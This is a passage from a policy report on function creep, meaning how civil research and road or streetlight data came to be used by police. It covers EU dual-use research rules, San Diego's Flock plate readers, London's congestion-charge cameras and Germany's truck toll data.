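Akkerman does document a contract with a different university company, ClanTect, which originated at the University of Southampton and has no connection with iBorderCtrl. ClanTect makes sensors that detect the heartbeat of people hidden in vehicles, and in 2019 it won a four-year framework contract with Frontex worth €400,000. British border officers in northern France also use its equipment. They found nearly 2,000 people with it between January 2022 and November 2024, though they told inspectors that it was "very hit and miss". ClanTect's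 success suggests that border agencies will buy university technology that does a narrow job with results they can verify. Officers can check a heartbeat sensor's alarm by searching the lorry, but they have no equivalent way to check a lie detector's.

Mobai, a Norwegian university spin-off in face recognition, is a more ambiguous case. It was a partner in iMARS, an EU-funded border project, and also won a contract from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases. That contract was for artificial fingerprints and facial images for testing a database, so it does not show that the agency adopted anything from iMARS. The company may have gained contacts and credibility from the research, but that is an inference.

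Police can also get a tool without a company selling it. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs a Tool Repository where law enforcement agencies in the member states can get non-commercial software for free, including tools developed with EU research money. This removes the sales barrier that Silent Talker faced and the need for a public tender. A tool's availability in the repository doesn't mean that investigators use it or that it works for them. There is no public evidence that iBorderCtrl's detector was ever offered there.

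It is hard to establish how often funded research reaches daily use. A study for Frontex by the research institute RAND (2017) found that member states often lacked the information about project results that their border guards would need to apply them. There was also no central database of border security research. Participants at a workshop for the study, mostly from national border agencies, thought that sharing information on the operational effects of research would be valuable, but disagreed on whether Frontex could feasibly do it.

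In *Horizon 2020-funded security research projects with dual-use potential*, Commission researchers Bordin, Hristova and Luque-Perez (2020) examined 349 security and defence projects from January 2014 to May 2018 and judged that 309 of them, or 89 per cent, could have both civil and military applications. This figure measures potential use, not the rate of adoption by police forces or armies.

### The rule on civil applications

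The 89 per cent figure is striking because Horizon 2020, which funded all these projects, required research to focus exclusively on civil applications. The rule applied to the aim of the research and, as Bordin and colleagues acknowledge, did not stop anyone from using the results for defence afterwards. It also allowed police and border technology, which the programme counted as civil, so iBorderCtrl could comply while developing an interrogation system for border guards.

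Dual-use research is research whose results are meant for or suited to both civil and military use. Under Horizon 2020, applicants declared it themselves in the ethics self-assessment, using a definition from export control law. That definition covers goods, software and technology subject to trade restrictions, so it misses much research that an army might find useful. Bordin and colleagues instead compared each project with a list of 167 fields of innovation in which civil and defence needs overlap. The most common matches involved cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. Because the fields are broad, the method probably includes some projects of little military interest.

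They were meant to help the EU avoid paying twice for similar work, which is one of the main arguments for ending the separation. Armed forces increasingly rely on commercial technology, and a company that makes drones or communications equipment may have to develop nearly the same product under two sets of funding rules. Russia's war against Ukraine and doubts about American protection have made this duplication harder to defend. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, argues that Europe must invest in critical technologies such as drones, cyber defence and quantum technology for its strategic autonomy. Science|Business quotes the MEP Eszter Lakos making a similar case for a "more integrated approach" after 40 years of purely civilian research.

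The EU has already loosened the rule in the current programme, Horizon Europe, which runs until the end of 2027. An amendment summarised by the European Parliament allows support, as an exception, for civil applications with military potential, chiefly through the European Innovation Council (EIC), which finances young technology companies. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reported on 17 June that companies with dual-use products can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. The EIC also opened a separate €100 million call for defence companies in areas including missile defence and drones. It was the first time an EU funding programme had offered to buy shares in defence companies.

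### Dual use from 2028

The Commission had earlier suggested exempting only the EIC from the civil rule in the next programme, but its July 2025 proposal for 2028 to 2034 would open the whole programme to dual-use projects. National research ministers supported the idea in September 2025, on condition that the EU set a framework and limits for it, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*.

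On 26 June 2026 the member states agreed most of their negotiating position. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) adds a "dual-use by design approach" to the horizontal principles that apply across the programme. It also lets the EIC support critical technology with a focus on defence applications, up to a capped share of the budget for innovation. A dual-use project could still have a civil purpose, such as a rescue drone that an army might also fly, but the EIC change could fund a product with no civil use.

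The European University Association opposes both in their present form. Analysing the Council's text, EUA (2026) argues that dual-use work should take place in clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. The Council plans dedicated calls but would also allow dual-use activities in the rest of the programme, which the association fears would erode the programme's civil character. It is most worried about Pillar I, which funds basic research. It also strongly opposes defence-only projects in the EIC and considers the budget cap insufficient to address this objection.

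Giving dual-use work its own calls, as the universities propose, has the practical advantage that a researcher or a city knows before applying that the results may interest the military. If such work can appear in any call, each partner has to work this out from the individual project, and the present system of self-declaration has not been good at identifying these cases. Security requirements may also spread to ordinary science along with the funding. The MEP René Repasi raised this concern in Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*, asking whether a larger budget is really a benefit if it comes with limits on how researchers work. Repasi has since become one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the package.

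Austria took a position between the two sides. In a statement for the minutes of the Council of the EU, it accepted dual-use research for the sake of European sovereignty but regretted that Horizon Europe would fund research with an exclusively military purpose. It wanted that money to come from the European Competitiveness Fund, a separate programme that is due to absorb the EU's existing defence fund. Austria admitted that it had not persuaded the others but supported the overall agreement. Its distinction between dual-use and exclusively military research would be easier to administer than a general test of military potential, which Bordin and colleagues found most security projects can pass.

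None of this is law yet. The Council's position leaves out the budget, which depends on wider negotiations over EU spending. Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026, two months later than the Council had expected in June, and asked for €200 billion instead of the €175 billion the Commission had proposed. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that the full Parliament still had to approve the negotiating mandate, and that talks could start only once the member states had settled theirs, including the overall level of funding. Until a new programme takes effect, research not covered by the exceptions for the EIC must still focus on civil applications, which still include tools for police and border guards.

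## San Diego: streetlight sensors that became police cameras

San Diego's police could use the city's streetlight sensors without waiting for a purchase, because the city had already bought and installed them. The iBorderCtrl lie detector, by contrast, could not enter service until a border agency bought it. San Diego has since shut down two generations of streetlight cameras. It shut down the first, which began as a civilian project, in 2020. The second was a police system from the start, and the city ran it until November 2026 under a local surveillance law that the mayor considered one of the strongest in the country.

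### Sensors for traffic and parking

In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on a lighting and sensor project that put cameras in more than 3,000 streetlights. The Sustainability Department pitched the project, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by PANA, an immigrant support group that campaigned against the cameras. The department said software would turn the images into data on traffic and free parking spaces, and that San Diego would have the world's largest smart-city platform.

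The police took well over a year to realise that the streetlights contained cameras. They began using the footage in investigations in 2018, and their requests grew over the next two years. One case was a fatal shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away from a jail, and prosecutors used the images to convict the deputy. People who distrust the police may well be glad of this recording, which makes it harder to argue that investigators should never have had access to the footage.

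The city had described the sensors as tools for traffic and parking, but no known rule barred police access in 2018. Residents began to ask who could see the footage and whether the police were watching them. Civil rights groups, privacy advocates and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition to oppose the system, which the city switched off in September 2020. At least some of the equipment stayed in place. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025), the installation fee for new cameras ordered in 2023 covered removing the old units at the same locations.

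### An ordinance, then 500 police cameras

In 2022 the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. The law covers any device or software used to collect information that can be linked to individuals or groups, including video cameras with remote access. Coverage depends on how a device works and how people use it, regardless of what a department calls it, so the original streetlight sensors would probably have fallen under the ordinance.

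A department that wants to use such technology must publish a legally enforceable policy on its purposes, permitted uses, data retention period and data sharing. It must also report every year on 13 subjects, listed in the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), including every outside body that received data, policy violations, unauthorised access, evidence of effectiveness, and cost.

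The city also has a Privacy Advisory Board. According to the board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), it must consider each year whether a technology's benefits outweigh its costs, whether civil rights are protected, and whether its use should continue, change or stop. The board can only advise, but the council holds its own annual review and can then cancel or alter an authorisation.

In 2023 the police asked for 500 new streetlight cameras with automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which record each plate with the time and place in a searchable database. The board objected, but the council approved the plan by 6 votes to 3, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). The council also extended the deadline for reviewing the city's existing technologies to 2026.

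Ubicquia, a company that makes devices for streetlights, supplied the video cameras. Flock Safety, which runs a national network of license plate readers, supplied the readers and the database. Voice & Viewpoint, a San Diego newspaper, reported that the five-year agreement was worth $12 million. Flock's contract was only an addendum to Ubicquia's, and the advisory board later recommended a separate contract that set out Flock's duties in full.

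The readers recorded every passing vehicle's plate, make, model and colour, along with distinguishing marks such as bumper stickers. The police could search these records for 30 days, and could keep them longer if they were needed for an investigation. They placed cameras in every police division, but Tamrat notes in Voice & Viewpoint that the network was densest in council districts 4, 8 and 9.

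The new system reused the old one's poles and its name, "Smart Streetlights". But this time the council voted openly on police use before it began, so the move from the first generation to the second was not function creep in Koops's sense.

### The searches missing from the annual report

Police agencies can search one another's cameras through Flock's network. California law allows this between agencies in the state, but San Diego's contract and use policy did not let outside agencies search its database. When the system went live in late December 2023, an incorrect sharing setting allowed other California agencies to search the data.

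A police lieutenant described the error in a memo to the advisory board 17 months later. McAndrew (2025), in *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements*, reported 12,914 outside searches between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. The daily figures attached to the memo add up to 12,814. The police had correctly excluded 795 searches from a day when no camera was running, but they subtracted incorrectly and got a total that was 100 too high. They repeated the wrong total in their revised annual report in October 2025.

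The incident was probably less serious than the total suggests. Only 7 cameras were running at the start of the period and 41 at the end. An officer elsewhere in California who looked for a stolen car across Flock's network would have searched San Diego's cameras along with many others, perhaps without knowing it. According to the revised report, 12,202 of the searches were for a full or partial plate number, and around half were repeated inquiries about the same plate. The police also say that no federal or out-of-state agency had access. But McAndrew does not say how many of the searches found a vehicle in San Diego, and the city had promised that there would be no outside searches.

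An internal audit found the error within three weeks, on about 17 January 2024, and Flock corrected the setting the same day. The ordinance requires departments to disclose unauthorised access, but the police left the incident out of the annual report they submitted on 1 February 2025 and, as Tamrat points out, denied that there had been any unauthorised access.

Because of this omission, the board had reviewed an incomplete record when it advised the council in April 2025 to approve the police report with modifications, in a memo titled San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report. The police noticed the gap only when they responded to an outside request under California's Public Records Act, and they informed the board on 13 June. McAndrew called the omission accidental, and there is no public evidence that it was deliberate. This report grades the duty to report as having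 held only after a breach.

The police then strengthened their audits. A sergeant already had to check each week that every search of the plate database carried a valid case or incident number. There were more than 140,000 searches in 2024, or about 2,700 a week, so a sergeant could check the format of the entries, but nobody could investigate the reasons for each one. New rules in April 2025 also required the unit in charge of each technology to examine at least 10 uses every quarter. For the plate readers, 10 searches would be about 0.03 per cent of the quarterly total.

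The board also found no practical independent way to confirm that only Flock and authorised users had access to the data, which Flock stored on Amazon's servers. The available logs probably covered activity inside San Diego's own account but not the wider platform. Flock had commissioned an outside security audit, but the report did not cover the audit standard's privacy criteria, and nobody at the city appeared to be reviewing such reports. The board asked Flock for a written assurance that it had followed the rules. The city could have held Flock to that assurance, but would still have had to rely on the company's own account of what had happened.

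The board had more success with a different breach. SB 34, a California law, forbids the state's police agencies from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The state's justice department published guidance on the law in 2023, before the cameras began operating. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that San Diego's police shared data 10 times in 2024 with the federal agencies Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection. The police said that none of these cases concerned immigration and that the agencies never had direct access to the database. The police stopped sharing the data only in April 2025, after the board asked them to align their policy with the law, and confirmed the ban in a written order in May.

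### What the police figures can show

Supporters defended the license plate readers by citing their results. Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, which presents the mayor's case for renewal in December 2025, credits the system with supporting 600 investigations and leading to more than 420 arrests since it began. It adds that police recovered over 440 stolen vehicles and other property, worth more than $5.8 million in total. By October 2026, police chief Scott Wahl cited more than 900 cases.

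The most detailed figures are for 2024, and the department's own totals help to put them in proportion.

| 2024 | Plate readers contributed | Whole department |
|---|---|---|
| Crime cases | 294 | more than 62,000 |
| Arrests | 208 | more than 31,000 |
| Homicides | about a third | 35 |

The readers therefore played a key role in about 0.5 per cent of recorded crime cases and contributed to 0.7 per cent of arrests, but to a much larger share of homicide investigations. This difference is plausible because detectives put far more effort into a killing than into a minor theft. The police say that four of the homicides would have remained unsolved without the readers. In another case, police found a kidnapping victim within minutes of an alert about the suspect's vehicle. Cases like these are better evidence than the totals, because an investigator can explain what the plate record added.

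The totals do not show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the system. "Supported" and "played a key role" are judgements by the department that wanted to keep it, and detectives might have found some of the suspects by other means. The police acknowledge in the revised report that they had no baseline for how long cases took or how many officer hours they required before they had the readers, so they could not measure the time saved. The advisory board asked them to compare their results with ordinary crime statistics and to look for older data, even if imperfect, on how many cases they had closed.

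Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the police also linked the system to a fall of more than 20 per cent in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence that the system reduced theft, because the city was still installing cameras throughout 2024 and thefts can fall for many other reasons. A better test would compare neighbourhoods that got cameras early with similar ones that got them late, or San Diego with cities that had no readers.

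Cost is easier to establish. The city paid about $3.5 million for the combined camera and reader programme in 2024, or almost $12,000 for each case in which the readers played a key role. These figures overstate the running cost of the readers because they include the video cameras and a one-off installation fee of $1.5 million. The property recovered that year, worth about $3 million, benefits its owners but does not reduce the city's bill. Better statistics would help in deciding whether solving a few more murders justifies the expense and a record of everyone's journeys, but they would not settle that political question.

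Nor do the figures reveal whether officers followed the rules, which was the concern behind the complaints about outside searches and federal sharing.

### From renewal to a unanimous vote

By December 2025 the council knew about the outside searches and the missing disclosure. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had drafted advice in favour of the readers, on condition that the police improve their report. On 5 November its members unanimously approved a tougher version, according to its *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The board advised the council to stop using the readers until the police had made the necessary changes, and found that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. The council nevertheless renewed the authorisation by 5 votes to 3 in the first annual review to cover the readers.

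In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the police had signed a further deal for Flock Nova, a product that connects license plate data with other personal information. Two council members had asked the department the previous December to consider other companies. Nobody had told the advisory board about the deal, and its chair, Tim Blood, sought a formal role in such decisions, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The council still voted in about June to continue the Flock contract. In September, the local foundation of the American Civil Liberties Union sued the city and the police over the cameras.

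Council members began to change sides in October. Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, blamed the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and said many people feared the cameras were part of it. Kent Lee, another former supporter, cited residents' fears and the city's tight budget. On 21 October Lee and the three other members of the budget committee voted to end the programme. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), a repost of Union-Tribune coverage, explains that those four and Whitburn made a majority of the nine-member council, but that opponents needed a sixth vote to override a veto by the mayor, Todd Gloria, who supported the readers.

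On 12 November, news broke that police internal affairs investigators had used the readers in a misconduct inquiry to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, who had both voted for the readers in 2025, withdrew their support, giving opponents a veto-proof majority. The next day the mayor promised to respect the council's decision.

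The police replied that their policy was not limited to criminal investigations and allowed them to use the readers to investigate specific allegations of misconduct. They had done so in six inquiries, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The policy did allow "official law enforcement purposes", which is broad enough to support that interpretation. But a department order of January 2024 had required officers to link each search to a specific crime, which is hard to reconcile with a purely administrative inquiry. The case also shows a weakness in the weekly audit, because a search with a valid internal case number could pass even though most residents would not have expected the police to use the system this way.

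The council had planned its annual review for December, but its president, Joe LaCava, brought it forward to 16 November because of the news. After several hours of public comment, almost all of it against the readers, the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police's authorisation to use them and end the Flock contract. It voted separately, 5 to 2, to withdraw authorisation for the Smart Streetlights. It allowed the police to keep dozens of other surveillance technologies.

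### How the city shut the system down

Officers lost their access by noon the next day, except for two administrators who kept theirs to wind the system down. Plate records that officers had already saved as evidence remain evidence. Everything they had not downloaded before the cut-off is due for deletion, and the city said it was working with Flock to erase it. On 20 November Flock confirmed that it had deactivated its services and disconnected them from the streetlight cameras. This does not confirm that the data was deleted, and, as the board warned earlier, the city has little means of checking what remains on a supplier's servers.

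The cameras were still on the poles after the vote. Ubicquia is to remove them at no charge, and crews were due to start on 7 December, according to FlockAware's *San Diego begins removing Flock cameras* (2026). *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) gives the deadline as 1 February 2027. The TRUST SD Coalition is watching to make sure the city follows through. No one has reported an attempt to reverse the decision.

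Other agencies in San Diego County run their own plate readers, which the vote does not remove. The city's police also listed a plate-reading tool from another company, Vigilant, in their report for 2024, and in 2025 they were working on rules for using plate data that other agencies chose to share with them. It is unclear how much of this access the police will keep after the vote.

### The ordinance and the politics

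The ordinance made it convenient for the council to end the programme. At the scheduled annual review, it could withdraw the authorisation and stop police use partway through a five-year contract. But the authorisation had no sunset clause, so opponents had to assemble a majority to end it, and until the mayor gave way they needed six votes out of nine.

The ordinance also strengthened the opponents' case by producing much of the evidence against the system. It required the police to report on sharing and unauthorised access, so the false statement in their first report breached a legal duty. It also gave the advisory board a formal reason to question the police, and the board's questions helped end the illegal sharing with federal agencies.

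But the same ordinance was in force in December 2025, when the council renewed the readers against the board's advice. The politics changed over the next 11 months because of fear of immigration raids, growing national criticism of Flock, sustained local campaigning and then the internal affairs scandal. The first two had little to do with how well San Diego's police had followed their own rules. The scandal did concern their conduct, but the public learned of it from the news, not the annual report. Politics therefore explains why the council acted in November 2026, and the ordinance mainly explains how it could act so quickly once it had the votes.

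The 2020 shutdown supports this view, because the city turned off the first system before it had any surveillance ordinance. It did so about two years after police first used the system, compared with almost three years for the second system. The comparison is rough, since the two systems differed and national politics had changed, but it gives no sign that formal oversight made the city stop sooner.

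A later council could authorise plate readers again, just as the 2023 council approved new cameras three years after the first shutdown. Removing the cameras makes this somewhat harder, because a new system would have to be installed, which cost $1.5 million last time. The ordinance would also require the system's supporters to defend it in public before the police could switch it on.

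## Road charging cameras in London and truck toll data in Germany

London's congestion charge and Germany's truck toll began as full civil deployments rather than pilots. They are included here because, for more than two decades, both have tested the limit on police use of data collected for road charging. Each system has to record where a vehicle was to charge for it, and in both countries the police soon wanted the records. London's police now have direct access to the congestion charge cameras, while German police cannot obtain toll data even for a murder investigation.

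### Central London's cameras and national security

The congestion charge, a daily fee drivers pay to enter central London, started in February 2003 with roughly 700 cameras. There are no barriers, so Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, photographs number plates and checks them against its list of payments and exemptions. According to *Road User Charging*, TfL deletes the images within 21 days of confirming that a driver has paid or owes nothing, but keeps them longer if the charge remains unpaid.

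In 2004 TfL and the Metropolitan Police agreed that the police should receive the plate data, solely to safeguard national security. TfL would not transfer anything until a cabinet minister certified that the transfer was exempt from parts of the Data Protection Act 1998. The Metropolitan Police's *Fifth Annual Report to the Home Secretary*, which covers 2012, explains that TfL thought it would be acting unreasonably without such a certificate. The Home Secretary signed one on 4 July 2007. The police could then receive the records of every passing vehicle instead of requesting those of a particular suspect. An amended certificate in July 2011 added cameras outside the congestion zone, including those of the Low Emission Zone (LEZ), which charges the most polluting lorries, coaches and vans across most of the city.

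In return, the police had to report every year to the Home Secretary and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. Their report for 2012 mentions no complaints, no new challenges and no requests from drivers for their own data. This is weak reassurance, because a driver who asked might have learned only that the police processed the data of anyone who had driven their own car in central London. The entire section on audits is also blacked out in the published version, so the public cannot see what they found.

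### From terrorism to ordinary crime

Boris Johnson, then mayor, promised in 2012 to open the cameras to ordinary policing. Cost was part of the argument, and the Mayor of London's *MD1439 Delegation to Transport for London (TfL) to grant the Metropolitan Police* puts the price of an equivalent police network at £32 million, plus £4.6 million a year to run it. In early 2014 the city held an eight-week consultation, which drew 2,315 online responses, and surveyed more than 6,000 Londoners in representative polls. Eight out of ten supported police access, and about half thought the police already had it in full.

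That last figure is rare evidence of what the public assumed. After seven years of police access for national security, many Londoners thought the police could see more than they could, which gave them little reason to oppose a plan to expand that access. The polls cannot show that the 2007 arrangement caused this belief, because people may simply expect the police to have access to any public camera.

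TfL also had no legal power to give the police a general feed. The mayor, however, had the power to do anything that would promote "social development" in London. Johnson wanted the legal obstacle removed and could do this himself. In January 2015 he delegated his power to TfL, on the reasoning that preventing crime promotes social development, and directed TfL to use it.

By May 2015 the police were using about 2,300 plate-reading cameras, of which 1,300 belonged to Transport for London, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor expands Met’s number plate cameras to boost crime fighting* (2015). The police received the plate number, time and place of each sighting, but no pictures.

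These sightings came to make up most of the number plate reads available to London's police. The Metropolitan Police's *DPIA relating to the re-integration of TfL data feeds* (2025), a data protection impact assessment, puts the total for the London area at 8 to 10 million reads, of which 6 to 8 million came from TfL. These are probably daily figures, since the police refer elsewhere in the assessment to millions of innocent reads captured each day.

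The police store their copy for 12 months, or longer if an investigation needs it, whereas TfL may delete its images within three weeks if the driver pays the charge on time. About 80 specialists can search the full 12 months of police data, and another 220 staff can search the last 90 days. Auditors review 5 per cent of searches that go back more than 90 days and 2 per cent of the others. That is a far larger sample than the 10 searches a quarter that San Diego's new rules required, although the auditors belong to the police unit that runs the system.

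### The emission zone cameras

In October 2021 TfL extended the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), which charges older and more polluting vehicles, from the centre to the North and South Circular roads. It installed about 800 more cameras and upgraded the existing ones. The upgrade ended direct police access to nearly all TfL cameras, at more than 700 sites, because of what the police call technical challenges and governance issues. This reduced their access more than any privacy rule in London ever had. TfL reconnected some cameras for the Queen's funeral and the King's coronation, but otherwise the police had access to only a few traffic-monitoring cameras for about three years.

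While the feed was down, Johnson's successor, Sadiq Khan, widened the permission. The Mayor of London's *MD2977 Delegation to TfL to grant ANPRC data access to MPS*, signed on 16 May 2022, replaced the 2015 decision and set out two stages of access. In the first, the police could receive still images as well as plate data from the cameras they had used before. In the second, they could ask for feeds from the new inner London cameras and from those planned for two Thames tunnels. Before each extension, they had to assess the effects on privacy and equality and show to TfL's reasonable satisfaction that access was necessary and proportionate. The decision also covered a London-wide ULEZ and any later road-charging scheme, so the police had a legal route to data from those cameras before they were installed.

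Sian Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly, challenged the decision along with David Farbey, a Green Party officer, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy. Their main complaint was that Khan had not consulted the public first, according to OnLondon's *Green Party AM in legal challenge over Met access*. Berry had been warning the mayor privately about a London-wide camera network since 2019, according to the London Assembly's *Legal challenge over Met surveillance* (2022). ITPro's *Legal challenge for Sadiq Khan over ANPR expansion, Met access to data* reports that the campaigners' lawyers pointed out that TfL had raised its own concerns in a 2020 impact assessment.

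The campaigners also objected that the police would receive images of drivers. The police reply that their system shrinks each overview picture to 25 kilobytes, which makes it extremely unlikely that anyone could recognise a face. They are probably right, and the pictures mainly help to catch misread and cloned plates. But the police can already trace a number plate to the registered keeper, who is often the driver, so most of the intrusion was present in the 2015 feed.

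The complaint about consultation is stronger. Khan based his decision on surveys from 2021, including one in London in which 84 per cent of respondents supported police use of plate readers. Support fell to 73 per cent for partnerships that use cameras belonging to TfL or local councils. Of the 2,537 respondents, 64 per cent were men and only 2 per cent were black, in a city where about 13 per cent of residents are black. In their own equality assessment, the police expected the readers to record some groups disproportionately, because inner London has a younger population and more black, Asian and mixed-heritage residents than the country as a whole. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the views of some of the people most affected.

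The challenge did not overturn the decision, but in May 2023 Khan told the London Assembly that the police would need a new impact assessment and a further mayoral decision before they could have the ULEZ feed. Baroness Casey's review had just found the Metropolitan Police to be institutionally racist, misogynist and homophobic, and Berry argued that all further sharing should stop.

The Greater London Authority's *EIR* (2023) reports TfL's estimate that the London-wide zone, which opened in August 2023, would need about 2,750 new cameras. TfL's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Checklist* for that expansion had already listed further sharing with the police among the issues to examine. TfL had about 4,000 cameras by May 2025, according to its procurement notice *Road User Charging Re-let* (2025).

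| Year | TfL's charging cameras | What the police could receive in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | roughly 700 | nothing |
| 2007 | the congestion charge network | plate data, for national security only |
| 2015 | 1,300 | plate data, for any crime |
| 2021 | about 800 added | almost nothing after the upgrade |
| 2022 | little change | images also authorised, but the feed still down |
| 2025–26 | approximately 4,000 | congestion charge data, but no ULEZ feed |

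The police have not pressed hard for the newer cameras. In November 2024, Thomas Turrell, a Conservative member of the London Assembly, asked whether the police could use the ULEZ cameras against vehicle theft. Khan answered that the police could request data for an investigation, and that TfL was considering a live feed from a limited number of cameras (Turrell and Khan, *Question No*, 2024). In their assessment two months later, the police sought only the cameras opened to them in 2015 and said they had no immediate plan to request the others.

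As of the latest known report, the police had access to the congestion charge cameras but not to the ULEZ ones. Thomas Turrell's *Use ULEZ cameras to tackle car theft, City Hall Conservatives say* (February 2026) attributes this to a letter from the deputy mayor for policing. The police had apparently regained access to the congestion charge cameras during the previous year. Changes in the law loosened the original restriction to road charging, first for national security and then for crime in general. The conditions on the ULEZ cameras are largely untested, because it is unclear whether they have ever stopped a request that the police seriously wanted to make.

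### How the German toll follows a truck

Germany began charging trucks of 12 tonnes and over on its motorways on 1 January 2005. It has since extended the toll to other federal roads and to trucks above 3.5 tonnes. Most trucks carry an on-board unit that works out its position by satellite. The system matches these positions to sections of toll road, and the operator, Toll Collect, bills the haulier. A driver without a unit can book a route in advance. Cameras on gantries and roadside pillars check that passing trucks have paid.

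The operator and the toll authority have to delete the camera records of vehicles that owe nothing or have paid as soon as the check is complete. They may keep the records of suspected non-payers for as long as they need them to recover the toll or impose a fine. The operator keeps journey records longer than the camera records of vehicles that pass the check, because it needs them for billing and refund claims. *Mautnetz und Lkw-Verkehr*, a joint report by the toll authority, BALM, and the operator, Toll Collect, explains that the data trucks continuously generate on their journeys also help to answer questions about transport policy.

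Germany's toll records are more useful to investigators than London's camera records because they can show most of a truck's route across the country, whereas a TfL camera shows only that a car passed one point. However, the toll records cover only trucks, so they contain nothing on a suspect travelling by car.

### The wording that failed and the wording that held

The first toll act, passed in 2002, allowed the data to be used only for the purposes of the act, but it did not expressly rule out the general powers of criminal procedure. In August 2003, before regular charging had begun, the local court in Gummersbach let criminal investigators use those powers and ordered the operator to give them data.

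The Bundestag, the German parliament, closed this gap in 2004. It kept the old sentence, which limited the purposes for which the data could be used, and added another that prohibits anyone from transmitting, using or seizing the data under other legal provisions. In February 2006 the regional court in Magdeburg upheld this ban and refused investigators access to toll data.

Politicians who disliked the result had to change the law, and an interior minister announced a draft bill to lift the bar, according to the Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. The group, which campaigns for civil liberties, objected that the Bundestag had approved the legal basis for the toll only on condition that the data were used for nothing else. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, examined the question in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung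 von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung*, a paper it completed for a member in December 2005. In November 2013 another interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, proposed police access to the data during coalition talks, but the parties dropped the idea after public criticism.

Friedrich's proposal followed an unusually clear example of how the bar on police use of toll data could hinder an investigation. From 2008, someone had been shooting at vehicles on German motorways, mostly trucks carrying cars. Drivers often noticed the damage only many kilometres later, so the police seldom knew where or when the shots had been fired. They suspected another truck driver, and the toll system held records of truck traffic on the motorways, but the Federal Criminal Police Office could not use them.

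The office installed its own plate readers at several places on the motorways instead. When a driver reported a gunshot hit, investigators estimated where and when it had happened, then looked for vehicles that had passed the readers on either side of that stretch of road. Thousands of vehicles used the same stretch, so one match meant little, but a vehicle recorded near several shootings was a much better lead. Mobile phone data helped to confirm it. In June 2013 the police arrested a truck driver, whom a court later sentenced to ten and a half years in prison.

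Supporters of access could fairly argue that toll records might have ended the shootings sooner, while opponents could reply that the police caught the gunman without them. The police's plate readers also recorded many innocent drivers, including people in cars, whom the toll data would not have covered. Investigators who were barred from the toll database had created another one, at their own expense and for a particular investigation. In 2021 parliament expressly authorised the police to use their own readers in this way when searching for suspects in serious crimes, with limits on place and time.

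The bar on toll data appears to be intact in December 2026, and no known amendment has lifted it. Prosecutors and two interior ministers tried to overcome it and failed. Recent changes concern how the toll is run. A bill published by the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the German states, created a legal basis for the toll authority and the operator to use data from a new smartphone app for toll checks. The amendments in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025) of 1 December revised the rules on emission classes. An earlier bill in the Bundestag clarified the use of toll data as evidence in proceedings to recover unpaid tolls and to fine those who had not paid.

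### France opens municipal and car-park readers

France moved in the opposite direction in 2026 with its RIPOST law, which makes it easier for the police and intelligence services to use plate readers that other bodies operate. The law also extends an experiment with algorithmic video surveillance. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), articles 44 and 45 allow the state to keep plate data for a year, let officers search past records outside a judicial investigation, and make it easier to access the cameras of cities and car parks. Intelligence services can also run algorithms on the movements of vehicles.

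La Quadrature du Net is a digital rights group that opposes the law, but the specialist news outlet Intelligence Online gives a similar account of the intelligence provisions. Its article *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes them as in effect a new intelligence technique. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, approved almost all of the law that summer. A car park's plate reader records a vehicle to bill its driver, much as the congestion charge does. Under the new law, intelligence services can use car park records to help analyse someone's movements.

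### The police case for access

The police argue that criminals use roads too, and that a plate record can place a vehicle near a crime when there is no witness. Investigators often learn which vehicle matters only weeks after a crime, so they want to store all the records in advance. In the 2022 decision, the Mayor of London credited plate readers with a critical role in the investigation of every major terrorist incident in the previous seven years. The police also argue that following suspects in person would take thousands of officers. They consider plate readers less intrusive than searching somebody's phone, which reveals much more than where a car has been.

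In a ten-week operation against violent crime in 2021, London's police used number plate data and other intelligence to arrest 332 people for 492 offences, with 129 of the arrests for violence. They also recovered 47 stolen vehicles. German investigators used Austrian truck toll data to help trace the driver who murdered a jogger near Freiburg in 2016, although they could not have used the equivalent German data.

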